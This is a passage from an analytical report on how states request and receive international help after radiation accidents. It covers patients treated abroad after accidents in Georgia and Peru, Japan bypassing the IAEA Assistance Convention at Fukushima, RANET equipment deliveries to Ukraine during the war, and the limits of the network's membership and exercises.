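The type of accident explains much of the difference. Radiography crews carry detectors and know their source is dangerous, so they can discover a mistake the same night. A cancer patient expects to feel ill during treatment, and a villager has no reason to suspect that a warm piece of metal is radioactive. Doctors can also miss the signs, as at Lia and Chilca, where the first doctor to see a patient suspected something much more common.

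The two later cases do not show that RANET made the first team arrive faster. Teams took about four days and one day to arrive before the network existed, which left little time to save at this stage, and two and five days afterwards. ERNET still had no applicants when the IAEA sent experts to Panama and Georgia, so the agency must have found the experts in other ways.

The first help came 11 days after the accident at Chilca, 34 days after the one at Lia, 74 days after the one at Ventanilla, and nine or ten months after the one in Panama. Help took longer to reach Ventanilla than Chilca even though Peru had the same treaty and network available and had recently used them. In both Peruvian cases, the government made its formal request within a day of the IAEA's offer of help. Giving the agency detailed medical information early might therefore save more time than shortening the team's journey.

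Four cases are too few for a firm comparison. Some doctors may also have received advice by telephone before a team arrived, in which case the first help came sooner than the table shows.

### Treatment in another state

When a state asks for treatment abroad under Article 2(5) of the Convention, the patient travels instead of the medical team. This makes sense for severe radiation burns because treatment may require a sterile ward, repeated surgery and a laboratory licensed to grow human cells, and a small visiting team cannot provide all of these.

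A foreign team often has to examine the patient first, partly to establish the dose. Tissue that looks healthy may die weeks later if it has received a high dose, so surgeons use a reconstruction of the doses at different depths to decide how much to remove. The state then requests treatment, and the IAEA looks for a hospital and, if necessary, for somebody to pay. After the accident at Chilca, a doctor from IPEN travelled with the patient to France, and the hospital there kept the IAEA informed of the patient's progress.

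The Assistance Action Plan for transferring a patient abroad should settle who will look after the patient back home and who would pay for a mistake in the foreign hospital, since Article 10 does not cover such mistakes. Article 2(5) applies only between parties to the Convention. Georgia was not a party in 2002 or 2016, so it depended on its IAEA membership and on the willingness of France and Russia to accept its patients.

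| Patient | Request for treatment | Admission or arrival | Interval | Where, and who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two men from Lia | 31 January 2002 | 21 February 2002 | 21 days | France and Russia, which probably bore much of the cost |
| Chilca worker | 1 February 2012 | 6 February 2012 | 5 days | France, with American funding |
| Chilca worker, after relapse | 18 May 2013 | 17 July 2013 | 60 days | Chile, free of charge |
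| Ventanilla worker | 9 June 2014 | 21 July 2014 | 42 days | Brazil, free to the patient and Peru |
| Soldier from Lilo, after relapse | May 2016 | March 2019 | About 34 months | France, with support from its government |

Only one of these transfers was as fast as sending a team. A doctor can board a plane within a day, but a hospital has to commit to months of expensive treatment. After Chilca, the IAEA called for employers to insure their staff and for a fund that could quickly pay for treating injured radiography workers. In its later report on Ventanilla, the IAEA described cost as a recurrent problem that had again affected the discussion about sending a patient abroad. Offers of free treatment spared Peru the expense, but the next patient would need another offer.

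These transfers also relied heavily on a few French specialists. The Percy hospital treated patients from Lia, Chilca and Lilo, and its doctors and French colleagues helped treat the Peruvian patients in Chile and Brazil. They taught the method to local teams, which gave Latin America more places to treat such injuries. But the IAEA warned that the Brazilian specialists still needed systematic training, because mastering the procedure takes long experience. An accident that severely burned dozens of people could exceed these hospitals' capacity.

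Treatment abroad can be hard on patients. The Ventanilla worker spent three and a half months in a country with a different language and culture. He received psychological support, and his wife stayed with him throughout, which the IAEA believed had helped. A plan that covers only surgery and air fares would leave out this kind of support.

The injuries can also return long after the first mission ends. Eleven soldiers at Lilo developed radiation burns in 1997 from sources the army had stored improperly. Georgia asked the IAEA for help that October, and hospitals in France, Germany and Russia treated the soldiers. One soldier, who had a skin graft at Percy hospital, deteriorated badly over the following years. Georgia asked for help again in May 2016, when its doctors could no longer provide the care he needed.

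He did not return to Percy until March 2019, almost three years later. The IAEA does not explain the delay, although it describes his condition as critical when Georgia asked for help. Surgeons repaired the wound with a flap of healthy tissue and stem cell injections. He had been in constant pain and unable to walk without support, but after the operation he could walk again.

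## Nuclear power plants: Japan in 2011 and Ukraine since 2022

Most known requests under the Assistance Convention have concerned people injured by sources much smaller than a reactor. When three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, Japan did not invoke the Convention. Ukraine has used RANET since 2022 to help equip its nuclear sites during the war, although it has had no reactor accident in that time.

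### Help for Japan without the Convention

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima plant's connection to the electricity grid, and about 40 minutes later a tsunami flooded its backup generators. Without power, the operators could not keep the reactor cores cool. About 160,000 people had to leave their homes, according to *Responding to the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Aoki, 2026). Aoki was then a US Department of Energy official and managed the data from the American team in Japan.

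The IAEA offered Japan help a little over an hour after the tsunami and again the next day. It also asked RANET members what they could send if Japan asked. During the emergency, 22 states, including Iran, offered Japan help through the agency. But as the IAEA's RANET manual records, Japan did not request assistance under the Convention, and the network played no part in the response.

Japan did ask for help by other routes. According to the IAEA's 2015 report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the government formally asked the United States for help on the day of the accident. A direct request to another country can invoke the Convention, but the IAEA attributes the help Japan received to bilateral or multilateral agreements and to arrangements that governments worked out during the emergency.

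An American disaster team that included nuclear experts arrived on 13 March, two days after the request. Specialists from the Department of Energy then made more than 100 survey flights and mapped the main contaminated zone, which stretched about 80 km north-west of the plant. US laboratories simulated how the accident might develop. The US military put the cost of its own operation at $88.5 million, although much of that operation was relief for earthquake and tsunami victims.

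The European Union coordinated much of the European help at Japan's request. Nineteen states offered money or goods, such as protective equipment and radiation meters, and a 15-person team went to Japan to organise storage and distribution. Experts also came from countries including China, Russia and South Korea, and foreign power companies and reactor manufacturers gave technical advice.

The IAEA sent its own teams with Japan's agreement. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2011) listed a nine-member IAEA team that measured radiation from 18 March, a week after the accident, and a three-member team that advised on food monitoring from 26 March. A state can therefore receive IAEA experts in an emergency without invoking the Convention.

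By mid-September 2011, 163 countries and regions and 43 international organisations had offered Japan help, according to the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Offer of Assistance from Foreign Countries, Regions and International Organizations*. These offers covered the whole disaster, so the total doesn't show how many governments could have helped at a damaged reactor.

### Why Japan bypassed the network

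Japan's alliance with the United States may partly explain why Japan never invoked the Convention. By the IAEA's count, about 25,000 American troops were in the country, and the two governments already had agreements and shared procedures. A review of the crisis published by the International House of Japan (2026) says the government drew on the alliance. A government that can call on an ally with helicopters nearby has little reason to ask the IAEA first. But the alliance is not a full explanation, because the Convention allows a country to seek help both ways.

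The IAEA found that Japan's nuclear regulator did not seem familiar with the IAEA's manual for emergency communication. The headquarters that directed the national response was not an official contact point for the IAEA, so the officials who knew what help Japan needed may have had little contact with those who knew how to request it.

Japan also lacked arrangements for receiving foreign help. Officials struggled to establish what the country needed and when offered equipment would arrive. They had too few staff to handle the offers and did not secure storage space quickly. Japan declined goods it already had, such as iodine tablets, and equipment that required training. The process improved in April. These problems also affected bilateral help. Aoki recalls that the handling of requests was at first "often chaotic". The problems therefore do not explain why Japan chose bilateral help over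 the Convention, but they suggest that invoking the Convention would have solved only some of Japan's difficulties. The IAEA could have compared offers with a single list of needs, but Japanese officials would still have had to draw up the list and receive the goods.

The most convincing explanation, at least for the reactors, is that RANET had no category for help inside a damaged nuclear plant. Japan needed pumps, fire engines and engineers who understood its reactors, and many of those engineers worked for private companies. Japan later proposed adding this kind of help to the network, which suggests that its officials considered the gap important.

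The explanation works less well for radiation surveys and forecasts of how contamination would spread, because the network already covered both. By 2008 the United States had registered in RANET to model radioactive plumes, and in 2011 it provided such modelling to Japan bilaterally.

The bilateral route was fast, but the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body, concluded that the two governments had difficulty coordinating. According to Aoki, the Americans struggled to get Japan's agreement to publish their radiation measurements and eventually published them with only tacit consent. The Convention would probably not have prevented this disagreement, since it does not require the host's permission either.

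Bypassing the Convention also left visiting teams with less certain legal protection. Japan has accepted the Convention's main rule on claims, but because the Convention was not invoked, the teams had to rely on other agreements or ordinary law. The number of offers suggests that this did not deter many governments.

### The 2013 reform

Japan proposed that RANET cover the "stabilization of situations at accident sites" and allow states to register equipment in detail, including equipment owned by private companies. RANET members and other states with nuclear power programmes discussed the proposal in Vienna in early 2012. The 2013 edition of the manual added assessment and advice for nuclear installations as a functional area.

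The IAEA acknowledges that this only partly met Japan's proposal. A foreign expert can now register to advise on a damaged reactor, but the new area does not provide crews to restore the reactor's cooling, and states list pumps and robots separately.

There are good reasons to concentrate on advice. An expert can give it by telephone, while a pump may take days to arrive and may not fit the plant's pipes. At Fukushima, the operators were already injecting water with fire engines while foreign teams were preparing to travel. Governments may also hesitate to promise that their staff will enter a highly radioactive building. But a country that runs out of equipment or workers may need more than advice, and the reform left it to find that help case by case.

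The IAEA also recommended that states arrange in advance how they would request and receive help, whether under the Convention or bilaterally. Such arrangements may be more useful than the new functional area, because foreign equipment is of little use if nobody can unload it or knows which plant needs it. They are also harder to achieve, since each government has to make its own.

### Ukraine's equipment list

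Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Its troops occupied the Chernobyl site for five weeks and seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, which they still hold. On 22 April, Ukraine used the IAEA's secure emergency website to send the agency and 31 of its member states a list of the equipment it needed. The list included radiation detectors, protective clothing, computer support and diesel generators, according to the IAEA, which said it would coordinate the response through RANET.

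Interfax's *IAEA chief* (2022) reported that 11 RANET members had offered equipment by 8 June. The IAEA added details of the offers to Ukraine's list to set priorities and avoid duplicates. The first RANET shipment reached Ukraine in July. The IAEA's *Update 86* (2022) reported that it contained more than 160 dosimeters and radiation monitors, and hundreds of protective suits, masks and other items. Australia donated some of the items, and the IAEA bought the rest with French money.

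This shipment therefore took about 10 to 14 weeks to arrive, depending on the exact delivery date. IAEA missions had delivered smaller amounts much sooner.

| Help | Request | Arrival | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| American team with nuclear experts, Japan | 11 March 2011 | 13 March 2011 | 2 days |
| First equipment carried in by the IAEA, Ukraine | Before the formal list | March 2022 | Not known |
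| More equipment carried to Chernobyl by the IAEA | 22 April 2022 | Planned for the following week | 3 to 9 days |
| First RANET shipment, Ukraine | 22 April 2022 | July 2022 | About 10 to 14 weeks |

IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi brought the first equipment to the South Ukraine plant in March, within five weeks of the invasion. He planned to take detectors and protective equipment to Chernobyl the week after Ukraine sent its list. If he did, the first help after the formal request came within nine days, and the delay of several months affected only the larger shipments.

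The comparison is not entirely fair to RANET. A mission can bring a few cases of instruments that the agency already has, but a large shipment requires offers, purchases, customs papers and trucks. In Ukraine it also had to cross a country at war. Ukraine's regulator thanked the IAEA and its partners for delivering everything "from door to door", according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine and IAEA welcome donations from Australia and France*. Much of the equipment was meant to prevent an accident, so a delay of a few weeks mattered less than it would for a patient with radiation burns. But a plant that suddenly needed a generator could not wait ten weeks.

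Two more shipments followed in September. One brought equipment from Hungary, Romania and Spain, and the other combined a Swedish donation with goods the IAEA had bought with French and American money, according to its *Update 108* (2022). By the end of the year, the agency had arranged seven deliveries of donated or purchased equipment, according to *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and Response* in its annual report for 2022.

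### Has Ukraine invoked the Convention?

It is unclear whether Ukraine's requests count as invocations of the Convention. The IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) states that the agency handles requests for nuclear safety equipment under its "statutory functions" and the Convention's operational arrangements, which include RANET. Since the agency's statutory powers do not depend on an accident, this wording suggests that Ukraine is using the Convention's arrangements without necessarily relying on its rules for emergencies.

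The IAEA also plans to send experts quickly if there is an emergency at a Ukrainian plant or involving a radioactive source. According to the IAEA's *Assistance to Ukraine*, the agency could do this under the Convention, but no emergency in Ukraine has yet required it. The agency therefore seems to distinguish its current deliveries from the emergency response for which governments wrote the treaty.

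The distinction could matter if someone were injured while unloading a generator. The Convention's rules on claims apply to assistance provided under the Convention, and a lawyer could argue that a preventive delivery does not qualify.

### Deliveries and donors up to late 2026

The programme has grown far beyond the first equipment list. By the end of August 2025, Ukraine had made 23 official requests for equipment, and the IAEA had arranged 152 deliveries to 29 organisations. Most of the deliveries' value was in equipment for nuclear safety and security, such as mobile laboratories, battery chargers and a truck for radioactive material. The deliveries also included medical equipment for plant workers and supplies for areas flooded after the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in June 2023.

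| Date | Deliveries so far | Total value so far |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 7 | – |
| About June 2023 | – | €5 million |
| About March 2024 | – | More than €8.5 million |
| March 2025 | – | More than €15.6 million |
| End of August 2025 | 152 | More than €19.2 million |
| Early December 2025 | 188 | More than €21 million |
| February 2026 | 204 | – |

The first two values come from two Ukrinform articles, *IAEA provides Ukraine with 5M euros worth of equipment* and *IAEA provided Ukraine with EUR 8.5M worth of equipment since war started*, and may not include every kind of aid. The March 2025 figure is from Global Issues' *Nuclear energy watchdog chief raises ‘serious’ safety concerns over sites in Ukraine* (2025), which gives €15.6 million as the value of deliveries since November 2024. That amount must be the total since 2022, because otherwise the later totals would be far too low.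 The December figures are from ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service.

The number of deliveries has recently grown faster than their total value. The first 152 were worth about €126,000 each on average, while the next 36 were worth roughly €50,000 each, or about €2 million in total. According to ReliefWeb, Austria and Norway paid for the 204th delivery, which consisted of 244 tables and 263 wardrobes for staff at Chernobyl.

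Supplying furniture through an emergency programme is connected with safety, because the people who run a nuclear site need somewhere decent to sleep. The war has made it difficult for staff to travel to Chernobyl. The IAEA reported in 2025 that its deliveries had improved staff living conditions there.

By August 2025, 30 states and the European Union had offered support. Thirteen states had offered equipment, 26 states and the EU had offered cash, and nine states had offered both. The cash donors included China and Saudi Arabia, so support was not limited to Ukraine's military allies.

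Deliveries continued in April 2026, according to ReliefWeb. In September Germany promised a further €1 million for safety at Ukraine's nuclear plants, as reported in UNN's *Германия выделит дополнительный 1 миллион евро на безопасность украинских АЭС* (2026). It also planned to give €50 million to repair the protective structure over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor, which a drone had damaged in February 2025. The €50 million would be more than twice the value of everything the IAEA had delivered by December 2025.

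### Why the money is extrabudgetary

Extrabudgetary contributions are voluntary payments governments make on top of the membership contributions that fund the IAEA's regular budget. The agency uses them to buy equipment that Ukraine needs and no state has donated, and to help keep its staff at the nuclear sites. Article 7 of the Convention covers reimbursing those who help, but not how the IAEA should pay for years of support.

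The regular budget would be a weak substitute for voluntary funding. By November 2025, late payments by member states had left the agency seriously short of cash, according to EEAS's *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Any Other Business* (2025). Using the regular budget could also bring disputes about the war into budget negotiations, while voluntary funding lets willing governments pay for the programme without persuading the others. In March 2026 the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution on the dangers of Ukraine's unstable power supply with 20 votes in favour, 4 against and 10 abstentions, according to Energoatom's *The IAEA Board of Governors adopted a resolution on risks* (2026).

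It also spares Ukraine the cost and lets states help even if they have no suitable equipment. But a request can wait for a donor before the IAEA starts buying anything.

The flood programme shows how long this can take. By the end of August 2025, more than two years after the dam's destruction, the IAEA had made four deliveries worth about €0.2 million in total, or about 5% of the planned help. Three had come that summer. Equipment worth another €0.2 million was awaiting delivery, €1.9 million worth was at some stage of purchase, and €1.7 million worth was still in preparation or waiting for the agency to allocate funds.

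Some delays had causes other than money. At the same date, nuclear safety equipment worth more than €4.5 million was waiting for transport to Ukraine, nearly three times the value of equipment still at the purchasing stage. Gifts can also be slow to arrive. Canada, Ukraine and the IAEA were still agreeing on an Assistance Action Plan for Canada's last shipment, and talks about delivering a Japanese gift had only recently resumed.

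Voluntary funding also makes it hard to plan ahead. In September 2025 the IAEA estimated that it still needed €22 million to continue its work in Ukraine at the same level until the end of 2026. This was more than the value of all the equipment delivered since the invasion, although the programme also pays for staff and travel. Uncertain funding is a bigger problem for staffing than for supplies such as protective suits, which can arrive late. The agency cannot easily keep experienced staff on site if it does not know whether it can pay them next year.

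### A long emergency in wartime

The Convention is written for a requesting state that can admit foreign helpers to the site and direct their work. Ukraine cannot do this at Zaporizhzhia because Russian forces control access to the plant, although the IAEA and the UN General Assembly do not recognise Russia's claim to it. In June 2025 Grossi had to discuss the safe rotation of IAEA staff with the head of Russia's state nuclear company. The next month the staff asked to see damage from a drone attack on the plant's training centre, and the plant's management refused.

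Ukraine can request help for Zaporizhzhia but cannot ensure that it arrives. Zaporizhzhia, the plant in the greatest danger, has had IAEA observers since September 2022 but has received much less practical help than the sites under Ukrainian control. For example, the IAEA's medical programme serves workers at the country's other three nuclear power plants and at Chernobyl, but Zaporizhzhia is not on its list of recipients.

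The Convention also requires a host country to protect visiting personnel, but no government can guarantee their safety during missile attacks. IAEA staff in Ukraine often have to take shelter, and fighting has delayed staff rotations at the Zaporizhzhia plant. RANET's ban on field work in unsafe conditions may be one reason the IAEA has relied heavily on its own employees. A team from a government that arms Ukraine might also find it harder to get Russia's permission to enter the plant.

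By the end of August 2025 the IAEA had sent 217 missions to the five sites. They involved 176 people, about half of whom had gone more than once and some more than 12 times. Because the agency has a permanent presence, staff on site could tell headquarters in Vienna about an accident almost immediately and help judge what to send. But that presence depends on a fairly small group of people continuing to volunteer or accept assignments in a war zone.

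RANET's procedures suit missions with a clear end point, such as a patient leaving hospital or a team finding a missing radioactive source. The assistance to Ukraine has no end date, and the needs keep changing. The network has still handled smaller cases. In 2022, it arranged for France to help a patient in Peru who had severe skin injuries after a medical radiation procedure.

The Zaporizhzhia plant often needs a working power line most, because its reactors no longer generate electricity but their fuel still needs cooling. In July 2025 the plant lost all outside power for the ninth time since the invasion and ran on diesel generators for more than three and a half hours. By late November 2026 it had switched to the generators for the 28th time, according to UNN's *МАГАТЭ договаривается о девятом перемирии на ЗАЭС после блэкаута* (2026). The IAEA was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire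 so that crews could repair a line, and Al-Monitor's *IAEA working with Russia, Ukraine on ceasefire to repair power link* (2026) confirms that it was negotiating with Russia and Ukraine.

Nothing in the Convention covers this work, which requires the Russian and Ukrainian armies to stop fighting. The IAEA has been able to negotiate because both countries still talk to it, and a single assisting government could hardly have done the same.

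The agency has also extended its work beyond the plants. In October 2026 it planned missions to 19 electrical substations that the plants depend on, according to Ukrinform's *МАГАТЕ направить місії на 19 електропідстанцій України* (2026). Attacks on the grid can endanger a plant without damaging it directly, although an ordinary assistance mission would probably have concentrated on the reactors.

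Dealing with both sides can make it harder for the IAEA to keep their trust. In November 2026 Ukraine protested against Grossi's plan to appoint Alexey Ferapontov, a Russian regulator under Ukrainian sanctions, as head of the IAEA's nuclear energy department (Basmat, 2026, *Ukraine protests IAEA chief's plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official as deputy*). Ferapontov is deputy head of the Russian agency that has prepared to license reactors at Zaporizhzhia. The department does not run the IAEA's emergency centre, but a government under attack may still hesitate to send details of its plants' weaknesses to an organisation with a senior official from the attacking country.

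### Iran and the Gulf

It is unclear whether Iran asked for or was offered emergency help after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. IAEA statements from the following months deal mainly with inspections. Grossi told the UN General Assembly that the agency was trying to restore its dialogue with Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (2025). The IAEA (2025) reported that by November inspectors had returned to many facilities that the attacks had not affected. The statements' focus on inspections is weak evidence that Iran made no request, because the agency can keep requests confidential.

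In June 2026, Grossi told the Board that conflict was endangering nuclear facilities in Iran and the Gulf (IAEA, 2026). On 17 May, a drone had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant then needed backup generators. The Emirates had joined RANET two years earlier, but it is not clear whether they asked other members for help.

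Iran would have reasons to be cautious about asking for help. In Ukraine, the IAEA's assistance teams usually include nuclear inspectors, which is efficient because Ukraine wants both inspections and help. Iran might fear that experts invited to check for contamination would also gather information about its nuclear programme. Foreign governments would also have concerns, because Iran has opted out of the Convention's specific immunities and its main protection against claims. External based support, such as estimating an injured worker's dose from a blood sample, could avoid some of these problems.

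## How often the system is used and how ready it is

The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre sends a team abroad about once a year. By the agency's count, the centre responded to more than 700 events in its first 20 years, from 2005 to 2025, and sent field missions in 26 cases, fewer than 4% of the total. Most states have never registered a team to help others. The published exercise results contain more information about paperwork than about how quickly help would come.

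### Events, responses and missions

The IAEA's annual report for 2020 has yearly figures for the centre's first 16 years. An "offer of good offices" means the agency has told a state that it is available to provide or arrange help if asked.

| Period | Events recorded | Events with a response | Offers of good offices | Missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 872 | 140 | 32 | 6 |
| 2010–2014 | 931 | 151 | 61 | 11 |
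| 2015–2020 | 1,439 | 249 | 32 | 6 |
| Total | 3,242 | 540 | 125 | 23 |

The centre therefore responded to about one in six recorded events and sent a mission for one in 140. The 20-year totals are consistent with this series, since they allow for about three more missions after 2020. They clearly exclude most of the agency's work in Ukraine, where it had carried out 217 missions by August 2025.

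The first column includes any event the centre recorded that involved or might have involved radiation, whether the centre heard of it from a government, a news report or an earthquake alert. An earthquake near an undamaged reactor can count. The IAEA recorded another 178 events in 2024 and considered the number in line with recent years.

Some of the 700 responses could also be little more than an exchange of messages. The IAEA's report for 2012 labelled the column for responses "actions taken", while the report for 2020 gives the same figures for the earlier years but describes them as events in which the centre and member states interacted.

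The figures also do not measure how much work each event caused. The numbers were lowest in 2011, when the centre recorded 105 events and responded to nine. That was the year of the Fukushima disaster, whose three reactor meltdowns presumably counted as one event.

### Why these are not counts of invocations

The annual reports have no column for requests under the Assistance Convention, and the number of missions is a poor substitute. That number leaves out requests that one state sends directly to another, and probably those that experts answer from their own offices. It can also miss repeated requests, such as the three that Peru made for one patient after the accident at Chilca.

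Some missions go to states outside the Convention. In May 2024 staff at Liberia's main hospital found an unidentified radioactive source in a maintenance room, and the country's environmental agency asked the centre for help. Two specialists arrived in Monrovia on 21 May, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Assistance Helps Liberia Avert Radiological Emergency* (2025). Liberia could ask for help as a member of the IAEA, but it did not join the Convention until September, so the mission is not evidence of a party using its treaty rights.

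Missions also differ widely in urgency. The only one in 2018 gave South Africa medical advice about an overexposed patient, according to the IAEA. The only one in 2020 went to Beirut after the port explosion of 4 August. Lebanese officials had already taken measurements and found nothing unusual, but wanted independent confirmation. Four IAEA employees and four experts from Denmark and France surveyed the port, hospitals and scrapyards, and laboratories in France and Switzerland analysed samples. The mission found no elevated radiation.

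The team reached Beirut more than a month after the explosion, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The delay did little harm because the team's main purpose was to reassure the public. It would have been far more serious if the blast had broken open a hospital's radiation source. Average arrival times would therefore mean little unless they were calculated separately for missions to reassure the public and emergencies with injured patients.

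### Who has registered teams

RANET has grown steadily but slowly. At the start of 2025, 43 of the Convention's 129 parties had registered capabilities, according to the IAEA.

| Date | States in RANET | Parties to the Convention | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 4 | – | – |
| June 2010 | 18 | 105 | 17% |
| 2016 | 30 | – | – |
| March 2019 | 34 | 122 (2020 figure) | 28% |
| 2020 | 35 | 122 | 29% |
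| 2023 | 41 | – | – |
| Early 2025 | 43 | 129 | 33% |

The 2010 figures come from *Emergency Preparedness and Response* (Martincic, 2011), a training presentation by an official at the centre. Denmark was the 30th member (IAEA, 2016) and India the 35th (IAEA, 2020). Growth seems to have paused recently, because the total was already 43 when the United Arab Emirates joined in March 2024 (Gulf Today, 2024).

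Two-thirds of the parties have registered nothing, although the Convention obliges all of them to identify what they could lend. The gap is less serious than this proportion suggests. Four of the parties are international organisations, and the duty applies only within each party's capabilities, so a small state with one radiation laboratory may have nothing to spare. At least 27 of the 31 parties with operating nuclear power plants are in the network. The likely exceptions are Armenia, Iran, Slovakia and South Africa.

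The members are concentrated in Europe. The IAEA (2023) named all 41 states that had joined by then, and they fall into these regions:

| Region | Members in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Europe, including Russia and Türkiye | 24 |
| North America | 3 (Canada, Mexico, United States) |
| Central and South America | 3 (Argentina, Brazil, Costa Rica) |
| East Asia | 3 (China, Japan, South Korea) |
| South Asia | 3 (India, Pakistan, Sri Lanka) |
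| Africa | 2 (Egypt, Nigeria) |
| Middle East, excluding Egypt and Türkiye | 2 (Israel, Saudi Arabia) |
| Oceania | 1 (Australia) |
| South-East Asia, Central Asia and the Caribbean | 0 |

Most states that have asked for help have not registered to give it. Bolivia, Georgia, Lebanon, Liberia, Panama, Peru and South Africa have received missions, but none was on the 2023 list of registered states. Brazil and Ukraine have asked for help and have also registered to give it.

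According to the IAEA, Kilian Smith, its officer responsible for RANET, has argued that every region needs its own capabilities because help moves faster between neighbours. That must be true of trucks, generators and mobile laboratories. Distance matters less for two doctors with little equipment, since French specialists reached Lima two days after Peru's request in 2012.

The detailed register is restricted, so it is harder to tell which kinds of help are scarce. The published entries suggest that countries commonly offer to measure radiation. The United Arab Emirates registered for radiation surveys, laboratory analysis, radiological advice, medical support and advice on nuclear installations, but not for finding lost radioactive sources, estimating patients' doses or decontamination. Brazil's entry, as the IAEA describes it, centres on surveys and laboratory work.

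Specialised treatment for radiation burns is probably the scarcest help that states have needed, since the same French specialists appear in case after case. But an official who searched only RANET for a hospital to provide it would have missed Chile, which treated the injured worker from Chilca free of charge in 2013 and was still not a member ten years later.

Some registered teams travel and others stay in their own countries, so the total number of members is not a measure of how many teams can be sent abroad. In about 2012 REAC/TS, the American medical centre, described its own team as the network's only deployable part, which suggests that few teams were then ready to travel. The description was exaggerated, because a Mexican RANET field team had already gone to Honduras in October 2010 to deal with a recovered caesium source.

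### What the exercises have tested

The IAEA runs Convention Exercises, or ConvEx, at three levels. The simplest exercises test whether national contact points answer. In mid-level exercises, participants practise particular procedures, including requests for help. The largest exercises simulate a severe emergency over a day or more.

In 2024 only 42% of emergency contact points confirmed the test messages they received through the IAEA's secure website, email, fax or other channels, down from 51% in 2023. This is the most worrying published result, and it comes from the simplest tests. The Convention requires these contact points to be available continuously. Some officials may ignore messages they know are tests, and RANET members may do better than average, though the IAEA gives no separate figure for them. Even so, if most contact points fail to confirm a test, the agency cannot safely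 assume that a real alert sent overnight will reach the right person.

The ConvEx-2b exercise rehearses the whole procedure for requesting and offering help. In March 2019, 17 states each received a different emergency scenario and asked for help, and 22 other states and three international organisations responded. They drew up detailed plans for sending survey teams, helicopters and medical support. Fifteen IAEA responders worked on the requests for three days and nights, according to Harvey's *IAEA holds exercise to test international capabilities for assistance in the event*.

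The centre thus handled almost as many simulated requests in three days as it had sent real missions in the previous 14 years. This usefully tested whether it could cope with several emergencies at once, but Harvey, who works for the IAEA, does not report how many requests received a suitable offer or how long the offers took.

The agency repeated the exercise in March 2020, as governments were closing offices because of COVID-19. Seventeen states asked for help, and 18 states and two meteorological centres offered it, with many participants working from home. Their plans included testing visiting teams for the virus on arrival. According to the IAEA's *EPR Insights* (2020), the agency would post the results and its evaluation on its secure website, which is open to governments but not to the public. In 2024 the agency held three such exercises, with between 22 and 35 states in each.

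Field exercises come closer to testing the help itself. In September 2019 experts from five countries and the IAEA went to Las Vegas, where the American hosts had hidden radioactive sources before an imaginary sporting event. The team found every source in a 35,000-seat stadium and a 6,000-space shopping centre car park. It also found the one person carrying a source along a crowded three-kilometre street, without alarming the public. The exercise is good evidence that specialists from different countries can work together, but weaker evidence of how quickly they can respond, because the teams knew the date in advance.

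The same problem affected the most recent large exercise, a 36-hour simulation in June 2025 of a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant. Bulgaria, Canada, France, Israel, Lithuania, Moldova, Sweden and the United States responded to a simulated Romanian request by sending field teams to practise measuring radiation. The organisers had spent months preparing and held six planning meetings in 2024 alone. The IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025) describes the exercise's design but does not give response times or scores.

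The agency and the states that sent those teams were already revising the RANET manual. They were also reviewing the template for the Assistance Action Plan in light of recent requests for equipment, so they may have learned more about what needed changing from the war in Ukraine than from the exercise.

Exercises also let states practise receiving help, which Japan found so difficult in 2011. This was one of Sweden's aims when it simulated an accident at its Forsmark plant in October 2019. Staffing for emergency organisations was one of the two weakest areas in the self-assessments that states gave the IAEA in 2024, and a country short of staff will struggle to look after a visiting team as well as its own population.

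### What an exercise leaves out

A ConvEx-2b exercise begins when the organisers send participants a message about an emergency. It therefore leaves out the time needed to recognise an emergency, which was months in Panama. The states playing victims have also agreed beforehand to ask for help, so the exercise cannot reproduce a delay like the 69 days Peru took to ask after the accident at Ventanilla.

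Offers are also easier to make. A health ministry can promise ten hospital beds without cancelling any operations, and a finance ministry does not have to find any money. Nobody has to give up equipment that may be needed at home or tell a technician's family that the work is dangerous. Lawyers can leave a dispute over immunity unresolved because nobody will be sued.

The states that take part may also be better prepared than those that don't, because a government that has never named a working contact point is unlikely to volunteer for a test of its emergency procedures. Around 40 states took part in the 2019 exercise, and even the largest, in 2017, involved only 83, according to the IAEA.

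Organisers could make some parts of these exercises more realistic by alerting a team without notice and recording how long it takes to reach an airport with its passports, instruments and customs papers. They could also ask finance ministries to approve a small but real payment. But no exercise can show whether a government will admit to a serious accident when its own officials may be to blame.

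### Why are there so few missions?

One explanation is that states seldom need a foreign team. *Experts Assess Implementation of International Conventions on Nuclear Emergency Response*, an IAEA article written after a 2022 meeting of competent authorities, notes that accidents at nuclear power plants are very rare. It adds that RANET had responded several times in the previous decade to accidents with sources used in industry or medicine, which are far more common. Even these usually injure only a few people. A telephone call to a specialist may be enough when the police recover a lost source undamaged or a worker has a small overexposure.

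The IAEA's figures are consistent with this. By 2020 the centre had responded to 540 events and sent 23 missions, so most contacts ended without anyone travelling. However, the figures would look the same if governments had talked to the agency and then declined help they needed.

There are reasons to suspect that some did. A request can embarrass a regulator, alarm the public or commit the government to costs it cannot predict. The agency made 125 offers of good offices in the same period, more than five for every mission. The gap was widest from 2012 to 2014, with 52 offers and only seven missions.

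But an offer does not prove that a state needed help. The agency makes some offers after earthquakes, before anyone knows whether a nuclear site was damaged. The number of offers also fell sharply after 2014, although the centre still recorded at least as many events in most years. This suggests that the agency became less ready to make offers, perhaps after a few years of extra caution following Fukushima. In 2019 and 2020 it made five offers and sent four missions, so states' apparent reluctance to accept help had almost disappeared.

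The individual cases suggest slow requests for help more than refusals of it, since Peru twice asked within a day of the agency's offer. But a government that hid an accident would not appear among the published cases.

Some states also get help elsewhere, as Japan did in 2011. A country with a close ally or access to a good private hospital abroad may do the same after a smaller accident, so the number of missions can understate how often governments ask for help.

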